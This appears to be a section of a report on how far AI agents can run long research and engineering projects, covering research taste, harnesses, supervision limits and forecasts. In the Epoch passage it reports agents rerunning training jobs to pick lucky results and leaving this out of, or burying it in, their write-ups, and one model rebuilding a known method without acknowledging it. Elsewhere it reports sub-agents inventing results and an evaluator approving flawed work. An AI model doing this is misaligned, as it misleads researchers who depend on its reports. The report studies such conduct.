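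The system card for Mythos 5.2 reports a comparable weakness in biology, where teams of people used the model to plan difficult projects. The model overestimated how novel minor variations on existing work were and misjudged which technical details mattered (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). Graders estimated that the teams' submissions would have taken 15 working days without the model, compared with 8.4 for submissions made with Opus 5.5. The model had become much more useful, though it still had this fault and no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

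Research can speed up greatly while people still choose the ideas. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a larger METR assessment, which found that capabilities at Anthropic had been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, probably mostly because of AI. In the table above, faster programming alone cuts 100 days to 19 with no improvement in taste. By the table's figures, such gains should soon run out, but according to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Perhaps Anthropic's tests also need fewer resources than before, or its researchers' taste is good enough to keep the agents busy for now.

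### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI tested whether agents could make a discovery comparable to a recent human one (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a new way to improve a language model after its initial training. Epoch compared their methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Neither agent had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

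Both agents could think of methods, program them and run the experiments. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement over a strong existing method, but it made training much slower. The figure fell to 15% when Epoch compared scores after similar amounts of time and left out improvements that broke the spirit of the task, and even this seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

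When they made little progress, both agents reran almost identical training jobs and picked out the lucky results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model), but it mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. If a change has no effect on a model's average score, but scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will typically be about 1.5 points above average. Someone who believed such a write-up might spend months building on a method that does nothing.

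Epoch also tested models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method without acknowledging that it had done so. Fable 5.1 started to implement SDPO but gave up after several negative experiments, although the method works. It abandoned the idea too early and probably also implemented it poorly, since a better implementation might have produced encouraging results. Neither model matched the original paper's results.

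SDPO is a demanding comparison. Researchers published it because it worked, while many human attempts to invent a training method presumably fail. Owen and Bye report no attempts by people at the same task, so the test can't show how often a good researcher with 3,000 hours of processor time would have done better than Sol. The test also covers only one invention. However well researchers would have scored, the misleading write-ups are a problem because someone has to check every claim before deciding what to try next.

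### Two rejected papers

Many research questions have no score to improve, so Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, had experts grade the results. They took the main questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when a model that makes predictions from tables is receiving unfamiliar kinds of data. Each agent had five days, later extended to six, with $3,000 to spend on the model and separate funds for experiments. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's version.

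On a scale from 1 to 6, the agents' papers scored 2 and 1, both clear rejections. The agents had completed all the engineering without help, including repairing crashing machines and running hundreds of experiments. Their first ideas were also good, and both reviewers recognised approaches they had considered early in their own work. The agents went wrong when deciding which of these ideas to keep.

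The agent on the personas project planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods. It got some basic positive results from the first, ignored the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. The agent on the tables project tried six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, mostly based on small or artificial tests. With 110 hours left, it settled on arguing that no such detector could exist, which its reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called a "huge leap".

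An agent can easily reject a good idea after a small test. Suppose a new method improves a score by one point on average, and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point. If an agent runs the old and new methods once each, the new one will score lower about 24% of the time. If it compares averages over 16 runs of each, this happens about 0.2% of the time. Both agents had the money for larger tests, since they finished with about 60% of their model budgets unspent.

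Kirgis and colleagues had seen agents rush in pilot runs, so they told later agents to explore for 48 hours before writing. A sub-agent, which was a second copy of the same model, could waive the rule if it considered the exploration sufficient. In the personas project, it did so the first time the main agent asked, so it was a poor safeguard against rushing.

AI reviewers also told the agents about many of the faults that the human experts later found most damaging, but listed them among many minor ones. In the tables project, the agent's own reviewer recommended a weak reject ten times in a row. Both agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than starting again with a new approach. They gave too much weight to the one outside tool that recommended acceptance.

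Unlike the agents in Epoch's test, these agents reported their results honestly. They dropped attractive claims that the evidence did not support, and the main agents caught all five cases in which a sub-agent had invented or misrepresented a result. This honesty did not help them choose better experiments. Pilot runs without extended reasoning had worse literature reviews and writing, but the same failures of judgement.

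Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tables project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's harness, Codex. Sol improved on the earlier run by finding real data of the kind the question called for, but it again produced no new contribution. It spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying different hypotheses, and had little left to test the one it chose. Opus had stopped with money left over, so no single instruction to spend more or less would have fixed both runs.

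Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions. The instructions also required a paper and did not let the agent report that nothing had worked, which may have pushed the agent on the tables project towards its negative result. The original authors had spent much longer on their versions, but the main complaints were about the choice of data and experiments, which more time might not have changed. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* adds that its team could not test Fable 5 because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. The same limits may have held Fable 5 back in Epoch's test.

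The faults resemble those that Hong found in Epoch's own work, where models settled for first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They may matter less in ordinary software development. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, an agent using the older Opus 4.6 and a similar harness built and released an iPhone app by itself. A developer can often tell early what a finished app should do, whereas the agents in the research projects had to work out which result would be worth having.

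### Why taste is hard to train

Reinforcement learning gets far less feedback on choices between projects than on bug fixes. A test suite can score thousands of attempts at the same bug in a day, while a company that carries out 200 research projects a year gets 200 results, many of them months after it chose the projects.

Suppose the company wants to know whether a model has become better at choosing projects, so that 20% succeed instead of 10%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual level of statistical significance, the company would have to carry out about 200 projects that the model chose and 200 that it did not. Evaluating one version of one model would therefore take two years of research. Training the model would require far more feedback.

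The scores are noisy as well. In 2014 and 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. A model trained on acceptance decisions would therefore be learning partly from chance outcomes.

It is often unclear whether an experiment failed because of the idea or its execution. Fable 5.1's negative experiments with SDPO would have given a good idea a bad score, because the score also depended on how well the agent carried it out. A company also doesn't find out whether the ideas it rejects would have worked, so a model that dismissed an excellent idea would never be corrected.

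Expert opinions arrive sooner than results, but they take up a lot of people's time. To check the ratings in the philosophy dataset, four to six people independently rated each of about 50 arguments, then spent a total of seven to eight hours discussing them. Models could also learn to predict what experts like, which is useful only to the extent that the experts are right.

AI reviewers would be much cheaper than human ones. Those built by Kirgis and colleagues reliably rejected the agents' weak drafts, which the researchers suggest might make them useful as a training signal. The researchers acknowledge that this is not enough evidence, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well. A better test would mix weak papers with strong, unpublished ones.

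People develop taste partly by watching their own ideas succeed and fail over many years. Agents can keep notes from one project to the next, but they don't necessarily learn much from them. Kirgis and colleagues cite an experiment at Epoch in which Claude Opus 4.8 and other leading models wrote down lessons after each attempt at a complicated board game but had not improved after 30 attempts.

### Predicting which experiment will win

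Training a model on experiments that other people have finished can avoid the long wait for results. Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of ideas for the same problem from conference papers. A model had to predict from descriptions of both ideas which one had scored better on a set of benchmarks. They trained GPT-4.1 on about 6,000 pairs, gave it a tool for finding related papers, and tested it on 1,585 pairs published after its original training data ended.

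The trained system was right 77% of the time, while off-the-shelf models such as OpenAI's o3 did no better than chance. On ideas about language processing, which human experts also judged, the system was right 64% of the time and the experts 49%. This is good evidence that training can improve at least a narrow form of judgement about ideas. It also suggests that people are a weak standard for this kind of prediction, although researchers may judge better on problems they have worked on for months.

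Published ideas are easier to judge than a typical list of proposals, because somebody has already decided they were worth developing and reporting. On unpublished ideas, the system was about 64% accurate.

That is modestly useful. Suppose again that one idea in ten works, and an agent looks at two random ideas and pursues the one it prefers. In 18% of pairs exactly one idea works, and the agent picks it 64% of the time. In another 1% both work. Its success rate rises from 10% to 12.5%, which cuts the average number of attempts needed for one success from ten to eight. Even perfect judgement would raise the rate only to 19%, because most pairs contain no idea that works. Choosing from longer lists would help more, provided the agent could come up with enough different ideas.

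### How far do the mathematical results carry over?

Recent mathematics by AI is the strongest evidence that models can already choose well between ideas in some fields. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a major problem about how closely computers can approximate the best answers to hard optimisation problems. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

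A model can't find such a proof by trying every sequence of steps, because there are far too many. It has to work on some constructions before it knows whether they will succeed, and give up on others. This is taste as defined here, even if the model also makes many more attempts than a person could. A list of solved problems doesn't include the failed attempts, so it is hard to tell how much of the success came from choosing well rather than trying often.

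Bad choices also do unusually little harm in the search for a proof, because a failed approach only uses up computing time and a proof checker can confirm the one that succeeds. Nor did the model have to judge whether the problem was worth solving, since mathematicians had already established that the conjecture was important. In METR's evaluation-design task, by contrast, much of the work was finding a question worth asking, and no program could check whether the model had found one.

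Some engineering work is much closer to a proof because the result is easy to check. If the company asks for a 20% lower bill on one training job with no loss of accuracy, an agent can try an unusual design and measure the result the next day. The mathematical results give good reason to expect agents to find surprising solutions to problems like this, at least when each trial is cheap. If the company instead asks the agent to make all its training cheaper, the agent might have to choose between improving the current system and spending three months on a replacement. It could measure the first option quickly, but it would have to do most of the work on the replacement before it knew whether the new system was any good. Whether practice on checkable problems will also improve such decisions is still disputed.

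## How far do better tooling and human supervision close the gap?

It is hard to train better judgement into a model, but a company can change the harness around it or have a person watch the agent and step in. How much these measures help depends on why the agent fails. For example, software can restore a lost note far more easily than it can supply a preference nobody has expressed.

### Failures that a harness can repair

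Engineers have fairly standard techniques for the commonest problems on long projects.

| Technique | Failure it addresses | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Written plan and progress file | The agent forgets what it has done and what comes next | The plan is wrong, or the agent ignores it |
| Fresh context with a handover note | The agent loses the thread or stops early as its context window fills | The note leaves out something the next session needs |
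| Small, tested increments | An early mistake spreads through later work | Every part passes its tests, but the parts don't fit together |
| Separate planner, builder and evaluator | The agent attempts too little or approves its own poor work | The evaluator has the same blind spots as the builder |
| Durable execution | A crash wipes out days of progress | The agent resumes a bad plan |

The simplest technique is to keep the project's memory in files. In *Long-running Agents*, Osmani describes using three: a plan, a progress log, and a set of rules that grows over time. He thinks someone could build a working version in an evening.

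An agent starting fresh with good notes can work better than one continuing a long session. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early when it approached what it took to be the limit of its context window. Anthropic found that summarising the earlier part of the session wasn't enough to prevent this. The harness had to clear the window completely and give a new agent a note on the state of the work and the next steps. This uses more tokens and takes longer, and the new agent doesn't get any information the note leaves out.

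Durable execution lets an agent resume its work after a crash. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026) gives the example of an agent that orders parts for a manufacturer. The agent collects quotes, waits two days for a manager to approve the price, places the order and waits three weeks for delivery. If its server has a 5% chance of restarting on any given day, and a restart wipes out its progress, the agent has a 34% chance of getting through those three weeks (0.95²¹). With durable execution, the software records the result of every step that involves the outside world. After a crash, it runs the program again, skips the recorded steps and uses their results to rebuild the agent's state.

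Prakash warns that durable execution does not guarantee a correct result. Suppose the supplier accepts an order, but the connection fails before the confirmation arrives. The record contains no result for that step, so a retry could order the parts twice unless the supplier can recognise the duplicate. The supplier might also raise the price while the agent waits. And if the agent picked the wrong part on the first day, durable execution will preserve that choice through to delivery.

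### Anthropic's planner, builder and evaluator

In March 2026 Anthropic described a harness that combines several of these techniques to build whole applications from a prompt of one to four sentences. The engineer who developed it began with web page design, where no test can determine whether a page looks good. Without special instructions, Claude produced safe, predictable layouts, and agents tended to praise their own mediocre work when asked to evaluate it.

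The engineer replaced the question of whether a design was beautiful with four narrower ones. Does the page feel like a coherent whole? Does it show deliberate choices, or just templates and defaults? Are the spacing, type and colours competent? Can people use it? The engineer gave the first two more weight because Claude already did well on the others. The criteria also penalised typical signs of AI design, such as purple gradients over white cards. The engineer gave the evaluator a few example designs with detailed scores to show it how to apply the criteria as the engineer would.

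One agent then built a page, and another opened it in a browser, tried it out, scored it and wrote a critique. They repeated this 5 to 15 times, which took up to four hours. For a Dutch art museum, the builder had produced a polished but unsurprising page by the ninth round. In the tenth, it discarded the design and built a three-dimensional gallery where visitors walk between rooms through doorways.

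Scores generally rose and then levelled off, though the engineer sometimes preferred a version from the middle of the run to the last one. Even first attempts, made before any feedback, were better than pages built without the criteria, so some of the improvement came from telling the builder what good design meant. A phrase in the criteria about "museum quality" had the side effect of making the designs look more alike.

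For complete applications, the harness worked in four steps:

1. A planner expanded the prompt into a full product specification. Its instructions asked for ambition but little technical detail, because a wrong detail would spread into everything built on it.
2. The builder proposed the next feature and how to test it. The evaluator reviewed the proposal, and the two revised it until they agreed on what "done" meant.
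3. The builder wrote the feature.
4. The evaluator clicked through the running application as a user would, checked the stored data and scored the result. If any score fell below a fixed threshold, the feature failed and the builder received a list of faults.

The engineer asked for a program for making simple video games. A single agent running Claude Opus 4.5 produced one that looked reasonable, but the characters in its games did not respond to the controls. The harness, using the same model, planned 16 features and built them in ten rounds. The agreement for the third round alone had 27 test criteria. The resulting games were playable, but the run cost more than 20 times as much as the single agent's.

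The improved program still had faults. A character sank into a platform, and a wall too high to jump blocked one level. Nothing in either version showed users that they should create characters before filling a level, which the engineer attributed to the model's weak product intuition. The evaluator also needed work. At first it would find a real problem, dismiss it as minor and approve the work. To make it useful, the engineer spent several rounds reading its logs for verdicts that seemed wrong and rewriting its instructions.

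This is good evidence that the harness can turn a broken program into a working one, but it doesn't show which part of the harness caused the improvement. The planner gave the harness a more ambitious specification, and the extra money could have paid for 20 attempts by the single agent, with the engineer keeping the best one. The comparison also covers only one program.

When Opus 4.6 came out, the engineer removed parts of the system one at a time to see which were still needed. The model no longer needed to build feature by feature, and the evaluator could wait until the builder had finished. Without the planner, though, the builder attempted too little. The revised system built a music production program in about four hours for $124. The evaluator found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the recording button captured no sound. The finished program could assemble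 a short song but was far from professional, and the evaluator was little help with the music because Claude can't hear.

### Three projects that ran for weeks

Other teams of agents have worked for much longer. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an Anthropic project from early 2026 in which agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run. Later that year, Anthropic and the company Axiom Math each had agents formalise a famous proof, which means rewriting it in the language Lean so that a computer can check every step. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes the longer of the two.

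| | C compiler | Fermat's Last Theorem | Classification of finite simple groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 16 | Dozens | Dozens |
| Time | Two weeks | 11 days | 24 days |
| Output | 100,000 lines | 13 million lines | 43.1 million lines |
| Human role | Built the harness and tests | Wrote the one-line goal and occasionally set priorities | Supplied a blueprint, directed the agents and consulted experts |
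| Specification | The C language and existing programs that have to compile | The theorem and a published proof | About 15,000 pages of published proof |
| Checker | Test suites and the established compiler GCC | Lean and two independent checking programs | Lean |

Carlini's harness was very simple. It ran Claude Opus 4.6 in an endless loop, starting a new session whenever one ended. An agent claimed a task by writing a small file in a shared folder, and if two agents claimed the same task, the version control software made the second choose another. No agent was in charge. Nearly 2,000 sessions cost just under $20,000, or about $10 each.

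This worked while hundreds of tests were failing independently, since each agent could pick a different one. It stopped working when the agents tried to compile Linux, whose core is one enormous program. All 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini solved this by using GCC to compile most of the files and the agents' compiler for a random selection of the rest. If Linux then failed to run, the fault had to involve that selection, so different agents could work on different bugs.

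Most of Carlini's effort went into such tests and feedback. New features kept breaking old ones, so Carlini added automatic checks that stopped agents from submitting changes that broke existing features. Agents would also spend hours running tests instead of making progress, so the harness offered a quick option that ran only 1% or 10% of the tests.

The compiler could build a working Linux and passed 99% of most test suites. But even with optimisation, the programs it compiled ran less efficiently than GCC's did without any. It also relied on GCC for a small part of starting Linux on common PC processors, because its own version of that part was almost twice the permitted size. Carlini tried hard to fix several limitations, but the repairs often broke something else. One agent was assigned to make the compiled programs efficient and another to improve the code's structure, so giving an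 agent responsibility for a weakness did not fix it. Willison reports that the compiler expert Chris Lattner compared the result to a competent textbook implementation by a strong undergraduate team.

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995, and mathematicians expected formalising it to take years. The agents failed in their first attempts because they lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively.

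They succeeded after Anthropic switched to Prove2Me, a platform that Anthropic researcher Tianyi Peng had built with colleagues at Columbia University. According to the university's DAPLab (2026), Prove2Me organises a project as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs. An agent can see which theorems still need a proof and what depends on them, so it doesn't have to remember the whole project. Agents can also use unproved theorems in a proof, provided someone proves them later.

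If one of those unproved statements turns out to be false, all the work that relies on it is wasted. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* explains that other agents therefore usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone worked on it, which caught several false ones early. The agents were much worse at estimating how long work would take. On the fifth morning, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of a major step, but they finished it that evening. One agent estimated that a lemma would take days, but another realised that it would need a result the project had expected to take months.

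Peng, who started the project, gave only brief instructions, such as to finish one theorem soon. The run used about six billion output tokens, which would cost $240,000 at the list price of the later Claude Fable 5.2. Lean accepted the proof, but the code is not yet in a form that Lean's main community library would take. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Kevin Buzzard, who holds a five-year grant to formalise the theorem, said that people learn nothing about mathematics itself from the result but a great deal about what formalisation can now do.

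The classification of finite simple groups lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. People did more in the project to formalize it in Lean than in the Fermat project. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues name 31 contributors and show the blueprint they gave the agents at the start. According to 虎嗅网's Chinese news report *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), the plan had 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks.

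This specification was partly wrong. Axiom counted 34 places where the agents had to depart noticeably from the published record. The most serious was in a 1986 proof, where a key claim fails for one group. Two veterans of the classification, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, helped repair the proof with a new theorem. A rigorous checker can therefore expose an error in the specification, but it can't supply the repair, so Axiom still had good reason to bring in experts.

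*AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026) describes FormaTheoria, a system that another team, at Tsinghua University, is using to formalise the same classification. It pauses at doubtful points and refers them to a person. Between January and August 2026 it formalised four key theorems in 994,000 lines, and running independent tasks in parallel made it 4.2 times as fast. Axiom's agents finished the whole classification in 24 days, but the two teams also differed in models, staff and probably budget, so the pauses may not explain much of the difference.

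### Why a product is different

In all three projects, people knew in advance that the goal was possible and had a detailed description of what counted as success. Agents could test most pieces separately, and they couldn't get a bad piece past the checker by arguing for it. After a failed attempt, the next agent could start from the last version that worked.

A company that asks agents for "a game people will enjoy" has none of this. A planner can write a specification, but the specification is a guess about what players want, and an agent can satisfy all of it and still make a dull game. A feature's value also depends on the other features. A puzzle that works well alone may ruin the pace of a level, whereas a correct lemma stays correct whatever surrounds it.

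In *From one Claude Code session to a team of agents*, Corwin (2026) describes developing a sailing game. A year ago, Corwin spent an hour a night on one feature. Now agents on several computers work around the clock, and the project takes in about eight sets of changes a day. Corwin spends the nightly hour playing, because the agents can make the game work but someone still has to find out whether it is fun.

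Many product projects include parts whose results can be checked reliably. In a game project, for example, a team could let agents rewrite the networking code against strict tests and have people do the level design. But someone has to divide the work this way, and doing so is part of directing the project.

### How much do people add?

The compiler and the Fermat proof show that agents can do long projects with little intervention, but they don't show whether more help would have produced better results. An experiment that varied only the amount of human help could test this. Such experiments are hard to run, and recent experiments mostly measure how much a better model helps a person.

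In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that fine-tuned a model, or trained an existing model further. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

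METR chose this design after problems with an earlier one, which compared developers' work with and without AI. In February, METR (2026) concluded that the earlier study was probably missing data on the most active AI users. Many developers expected such large gains from AI that they no longer wanted to take part under the study's conditions, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. Some also chose different tasks when they could use agents. The new design avoids both problems by fixing the task and giving everyone an AI.

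The drawback is that the pilot addresses a narrower question. It shows that a better model saves a person time on a task with a clear score, where agents are already strong. It doesn't cover any gain from taking on new kinds of work, which METR counts as a separate measure of uplift. The 1.8 figure also doesn't show how much the people contributed. Their contribution was small if Fable 5 could have reached the same speed alone in an afternoon, but essential if it would have got stuck after an hour. Runs with the same model and computing budget but no person would show which was the case.

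The AI company Prime Intellect had agents work alone on a comparable problem, training a small language model in as few steps as possible. The starting script needed 3,290 steps, and the latest claimed record was 2,600. GPT-5.5 got down to 3,234 steps, which closed 8.1% of the gap, and came 18th. That leaves a lot of room for human ideas, but GPT-5.5 is well behind current models, and the people who set such records have had much longer to work on them.

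In everyday work, agents still need help with a large share of tasks. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without intervention. That rate is manageable for a company when one person is helping one agent, but it becomes a problem when the same person is helping twenty.

### When the supervisor becomes the limit

Suppose an agent works for two hours on average before it needs a person, and the person then spends 15 minutes on it. Someone who did nothing else could keep at most eight agents working (120/15). The real number is lower, because agents will sometimes need help at the same time and have to wait. If both times vary at random (following an exponential distribution), the averages are as follows.

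| Agents | Working at any moment | Waiting or getting help |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.4 | 0.6 |
| 8 | 6.1 | 1.9 |
| 16 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 32 | 8.0 | 24.0 |

Going from 4 agents to 8 nearly doubles the work done, but going from 16 to 32 adds almost nothing. If agents work for four hours between interventions, the number a supervisor can keep working rises from 8 to 16. But if their rarer problems each take half an hour to resolve, that number falls back to 8. Letting agents do other work while they wait helps, but the supervisor's time is still limited.

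Supervisors can also respond by spending less time on each agent. If Corwin's hour of play had to cover eight sets of changes, each would get seven and a half minutes. That may be enough to notice that a ship handles badly, but probably not to find a fault that appears once in a hundred voyages.

METR has a more general formula for how work that AI doesn't speed up limits the total. In July, METR (2026) divided research into coding and everything else. If coding takes a share β of a researcher's time before AI and then becomes g times as fast, the researcher's output rises by a factor of

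U = [β g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

Here σ measures how easily extra code can make up for a shortage of the other work. At σ = 0 it can't make up for it at all, because every project needs the two in fixed proportions. The table assumes that coding took half the researcher's time. (At σ = 1 the formula divides by zero, but its value approaches g^β.)

| σ | Coding 10 times as fast | Coding 100 times as fast |
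|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 2 | 5.5 | 50.5 |

METR does not know which value of σ is right for AI research, so it tests a range. At σ = 0, making coding another ten times as fast barely raises output, while at σ = 2 it multiplies output by nine. σ is high if researchers can replace careful thought with many cheap experiments. It seems closer to the low end for deciding what a company wants, since more code does little to settle that.

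Agents could supervise other agents to get round the limit. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) finds that agents work together efficiently when one can use another like a tool, with a clear request and a clear result, but struggle when they have to deal with one another as long-lived equals. This fits the Fermat project, where agents that had lost track of the work recovered once a shared graph defined each task. A hierarchy of agents still needs a person at the top, and a lead agent that misunderstands the mandate will pass its mistake on to all the others.

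Leaving a large team of agents on the wrong task is also expensive. Udinmwen reports that the heaviest users among OpenAI's researchers spend as much as $23,000 a day on coding agents, so a misdirected day can cost more than the entire C compiler did.

### Whose judgement is it?

One objection to these successes is that a harness only stores its designer's judgement and doesn't give the agent any of its own. Carlini decided what a useful test was, and Anthropic's engineer kept correcting the evaluator until its verdicts seemed reasonable. AI Engineer's summary of a talk by two Anthropic staff points out that an audience sees an agent build a web browser from a single prompt, but usually doesn't see the harness that preserved its progress and determined whether the browser worked.

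The objection is right about where the standards came from, but that matters less if a designer has to supply them only once. In a small experiment by Anthropic researchers, for example, agents on three personal subscriptions used Prove2Me to formalise another major theorem besides Fermat's, about writing odd numbers as sums of three primes, in three days. Nobody had to invent a new standard, because Lean checks every proof by the same rules. Standards for products apply less widely. The four design criteria can improve thousands of web pages, but they were little use for judging a song.

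Another reply is that newer models need less of the harness. Anthropic's engineer describes each component as an assumption about what the model can't do alone, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* adds that these assumptions can become outdated. Sonnet 4.5 had needed fresh starts because it tended to end its work early. Opus 4.5 largely didn't, so the engineer could drop them. With Opus 4.6, the engineer no longer needed to divide the work into small rounds.

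*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a larger example, in which 1,000 agents reproduced the Fermat proof with general tools and a shared database. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the model formalised the theorem in 30 hours, about a ninth of the original time. Much of that speedup may come from using many more agents. The more interesting change is that they worked without a platform designed for mathematics.

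The help that newer models no longer needed was mostly with memory, working for long periods and dividing up work. They still needed to be given a goal and a checker. The planner is a partial exception because it decides what an application should contain, which people used to decide. But it had been instructed to be ambitious, and nobody tested whether users wanted the 16 features it chose. An engineer who wanted a small, simple program would have had to ask for one.

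Even the simpler fixes are unfinished. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* includes advice for when the model stops before the work is done or repeats existing code instead of merging it. It also covers instructions written for earlier models, which may no longer suit this one. Anthropic's engineer doesn't expect useful harnesses to disappear as models improve, because each new model also makes possible harder projects that need their own support.

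## Is the remaining gap an engineering problem or a deeper limit?

People still supply the goal and the standard for judging the result, even with newer models and better harnesses. Calling this a "deeper limit" could mean that no AI system could ever make those decisions, that today's training methods can't produce one that could, or only that building one will take a lot of time and money. There are five common explanations of the gap, and each makes a testable prediction.

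### The trend will close the gap

The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025, expects current progress to close the gap soon. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's authors, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that he thought it slightly more likely than not that AI companies would fully automate AI research in 2027, though it might take until 2028 or 2029. He thinks agents could do this before they are good at everything, and he expects automated research to speed up AI progress so much that their other weaknesses, such as how much data they need to learn something, soon "melt away".

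Growth has not slowed when people expected it to, which is good evidence for this view. In early 2026, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* attributed the fast growth since 2024 to companies using a growing share of their computing power for reinforcement learning. The computing power used for reinforcement learning could grow faster than the total only until it made up a sizeable share of it, so the post forecast a return to a doubling time of seven months in 2026 or 2027. In November 2026, the reported doubling time was still about 3.6 months.

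The next year should be a clearer test. If the length of task that agents can finish starts at one working week and keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach about 500 hours, or three working months, by the end of 2027. If it doubles every seven months, it will reach only about 150 hours.

But METR's trend mostly concerns tasks that a program can score, so it can't show when agents will become good at choosing tasks. Kokotajlo's forecast depends on a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, which Erdil doubts. For the loop to work, AI systems would have to get far more research out of the same chips and roughly the same data, and the gains would have to continue through many orders of magnitude. Erdil gives this a 10–20% chance of happening within three years and has a median date of 2040 for full automation.

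Erdil and Kokotajlo agree that these probabilities are not hugely different, and that either is high enough to need a serious plan. Erdil predicts that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Neither would be much evidence about engineering projects. Erdil's forecast would look much worse if, before 2030, an AI company no longer needed people to choose its research directions. Kokotajlo's would look much worse if every AI company still needed people for this by then.

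### Every extra nine costs as much as the last

Engineers call 90% reliability one nine, 99% two nines and 99.9% three. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's AI work on self-driving cars, said on Patel's podcast in October 2025 that each nine takes about as much work as the one before. Impressive demonstrations of self-driving go back to the 1980s, and he estimated that five years at Tesla had added two or three nines. He expected useful agents to take about a decade for similar reasons.

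*The Wall Confronting Reliable Coding Agent Autonomy* (Gorman, 2026) applies the same rule to coding agents, saying that getting from 90% to 99% reliability is as hard as getting to 90% was, and that getting to 99.9% is just as hard again. But it also describes effort as rising exponentially towards infinity as reliability approaches 100%, which is a different claim. If every nine takes the same effort, reaching 99.99% takes four times as much effort as reaching 90%, but if every nine takes ten times as much as the last, it takes 1,111 times as much.

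Only the second of these would be much of a barrier. If each extra nine of reliability takes the same amount of work, progress can still be as fast as METR's data shows. Under Ord's half-life model, agents gain a nine on tasks of a given length about once a year at the recent pace. That would be slow for a company that needed five nines, but it is much faster than self-driving cars improved.

The cost of finding rare failures is a better reason to expect a limit. To see ten failures, a tester needs about 100 runs of an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, 1,000 runs at 99% and 10,000 at 99.9%. Anthropic's C compiler project cost about $10,000 a week. At that price, 10,000 week-long runs would cost $100 million, even if every fault were easy to fix once found.

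Software has an advantage over driving because a company can often test a change before using it and undo it if something goes wrong. Many software projects may therefore need only two nines of reliability, while a car needs many more. Longer unsupervised runs need better checks, and at some length the checks cost more than the extra autonomy saves, so Gorman suspects that the cheapest arrangement will keep a person involved. That prediction would be wrong if companies routinely saved money by leaving agents alone for weeks on important software.

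### Skills learned on checkable work don't transfer

Reinforcement learning needs a score, so it works best where a program can check the result. On this explanation, agents are weak at choosing goals because practice on bug fixes and proofs does little to improve their judgement. Ord, quoted by Patel (2026) in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, makes a similar point about mathematics: AI systems are starting to automate proof, but "there is currently very little evidence that they can ask powerful questions".

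Weak transfer from checkable tasks to judgement tasks can be mistaken for a permanent limit. Suppose a tenfold improvement on checkable tasks improves performance on judgement tasks by a factor of 10^t, where t measures how well the skill transfers. If performance on checkable tasks improves tenfold each year, judgement would improve as follows.

| Transfer | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|
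| t = 1 | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| t = 0.5 | 3.2 times | 32 times |
| t = 0.2 | 1.6 times | 4 times |
| t = 0 | none | none |

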